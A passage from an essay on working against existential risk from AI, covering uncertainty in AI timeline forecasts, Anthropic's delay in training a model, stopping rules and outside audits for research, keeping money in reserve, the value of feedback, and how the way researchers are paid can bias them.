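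These figures look more exact than they are. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model come from data and that the rest are intuitive guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticized an earlier version in which changing one uncertain value could move the date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The forecasters have since added other methods that depend less on that value, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) still gives wide ranges. Lifland puts a 10% chance on automated coding arriving before June 2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after October 2070. The estimated delay may be less sensitive to these guesses than the date is, because the runs with and without the delay use the same guesses and some of the errors cancel.

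The forecasters can also leave something important out of the model by accident. Until recently, it didn't include the time companies need to retrain their systems with new methods, which matters a good deal for judging a delay in training. The forecasters say there may be similar omissions they haven't thought of.

Even a perfect estimate of the delay would cover only one intermediate result. It wouldn't cover what Anthropic did with the six weeks, or whether the announcement made rivals or legislators more willing to slow down. If Anthropic's engineers used the time to close a gap through which someone would have stolen the model, that could matter far more than three days. Lifland also values the 14-day rule partly as practice for longer waits. But supporters of the delay need separate evidence for these benefits and can't assume that they make up the difference.

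### Deciding beforehand when to stop

Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic also decides what "satisfied" means. A stopping rule is more useful if it specifies the result that will trigger it, because people who have worked on something for months can easily find reasons to be satisfied.

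Before her first test, the researcher could decide to drop the line of work if its probability of helping falls below 5%. She would then continue after two failures and stop after the third. She should also write down what counts as a failure and what she will do next if she stops. Otherwise, stopping may feel like giving up on the problem, and she will put it off.

When the AI Futures Project's forecasters checked their earlier predictions, the survey they had chosen to measure how much the public thinks about AI showed no progress. But AI seemed much more prominent to them than it had a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader said he trusted the survey more than their impression, because they mostly hear from people who react to AI news. One of the forecasters agreed that the chosen measure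 deserves more trust without other evidence, but said that other figures, such as the number of members of Congress who talk about catastrophic AI risk, could outweigh it. That is reasonable, as long as the forecasters look just as hard for figures that count against them.

No rule avoids both kinds of mistake. If the researcher stops only after three failures in three tests, she will abandon a useful line of work 2.7% of the time (0.3³), but she will stop a useless one only 34% of the time (0.7³). If she stops after two failures in three, she will abandon 22% of useful lines and 78% of useless ones. Stopping after two failures makes sense if she has something promising to move to, or if each test takes a year and the danger may be three years away.

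### Asking someone else

An outsider is less likely than an insider to excuse a failed test. Anthropic let METR examine its internal data and interview its staff. A few weeks before the delay, WPXI reports, METR found that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Someone who knew only about the delay might have thought Anthropic was slowing down.

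Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. The best evidence that the schedule really changed is Anthropic's share prospectus, because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month.

A review of existential risk has to come before the failure, since nobody could investigate extinction afterwards. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests that several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, estimate the risk a company will create over a coming period. Their estimates would be averaged, but agreement wouldn't prove them right, because they would be judging an event that has never happened. The Project also acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for lower figures.

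In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports outside audits but doubts they have enough force. A company can write a required risk report that satisfies the letter of the law but evades its purpose. He adds that AI companies have not let evaluators see everything an employee can, partly to protect trade secrets. A review is most informative when the reviewer chooses what to examine and can publish unwelcome findings. A lone researcher can arrange something similar by letting a colleague who expects her method to fail choose the next test.

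### Keeping something in reserve

Someone who commits everything to one plan can't switch when a test fails, or when something unexpected makes another plan possible. At the end of 2024 MIRI had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years, and it generally tries to keep at least that much. The reserve lets it change direction without first persuading new donors.

Skills and tools can take longer to obtain than money. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. They didn't ask for an immediate slowdown. If an accident made governments willing to sign an agreement, that willingness might last three months, while training inspectors might take a year. A team that started training them only after the accident would then miss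 the opening. If the chance of such an opening is 10% each year, the chance of at least one in five years is 41%.

Preparations of this kind are hard to judge because they have no visible effect until the opening comes. The team can still test them with a drill in which inspectors try to find a hidden training run in a mock data centre. If the inspectors fail three times, the inspection method needs to change, whether or not a treaty is likely.

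How much money to keep in reserve depends on how much time is left. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence could arrive in 2027 but may well not. He says a plan is bad if it assumes more time than that, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer. MIRI's two years of reserves seem a sensible compromise, though any money still unspent when the danger arrives will not have helped.

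### Whether to prefer work with feedback

A critic could accept all of this and conclude that people working on existential risk should switch to problems that give them feedback. A charity that distributes mosquito nets can count cases of malaria and change its methods if the number doesn't fall, but people working on existential risk may repeat the same mistake for decades.

Feedback is valuable because it lets people change course. For example, the researcher might have two unrelated lines of work, each with a 30% chance of helping, and time to complete only one. If she picks one without testing it, her chance of completing something useful is 30%. If she can first apply the test described earlier to one of them, and switch to the other if the first fails, her chance rises to about 38%. An untestable line of work with a 40% chance of helping would still be a better choice than either of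 these.

The same goes for choosing between problems. On the earlier figures, the mathematicians' work would be a better use of the money than mosquito nets even if Gowers had overestimated its effect by a factor of 1,600. If they wasted 90% of their effort for lack of feedback, the effect would be only ten times smaller, which is well within that margin. But the margin doesn't help if they do harm and, without feedback, never notice.

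The critic is right about plans that no result short of survival or extinction could count against. Supporters of such a plan have no way to learn that it is failing, and they probably had little reason to believe in it to begin with. A duty to try doesn't require anyone to follow it, because the duty applies only when there are grounds for thinking the work will help. But the answer is usually to look for a plan with better tests, and to look for another problem only if that fails. If everyone moved to problems with good feedback, nobody would be working on those where the first clear result is the disaster.

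### Being paid to solve it

MIRI's history also invites a less charitable reading. After deciding that its main work would not succeed in time, MIRI found other work on the same danger and invited donations for it. Its staff would lose their jobs and some of their standing if the danger turned out to be small, so they may come to need it to be serious.

MIRI's case offers some evidence against this. MIRI gave up the research it was known for without knowing how many of its funders would pay for policy work. Soares has stopped saving for retirement and will be poorer for it if he is wrong. This suggests he is sincere, but sincere people can be mistaken. An organization can also become more certain without any dishonesty, if people who stop worrying leave and those who remain choose the replacements.

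AI companies have a motive to believe the danger is manageable, and they can also profit from looking careful. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the stock that day for an unrelated reason, so it is unclear how much of the rise the announcement caused.

A motive to believe something doesn't make it false. Firefighters, for example, can be right about fires even though they are paid to put them out. But the danger of bias is a reason to change how researchers are paid. A funder could promise a researcher a year's salary and help with a new project if she reports that her current one has failed, so that she can report honestly without losing her job. To check whether she has come to depend on the problem continuing, the funder could ask her to write down, before the next results come in, what evidence would convince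 her that the danger had passed.
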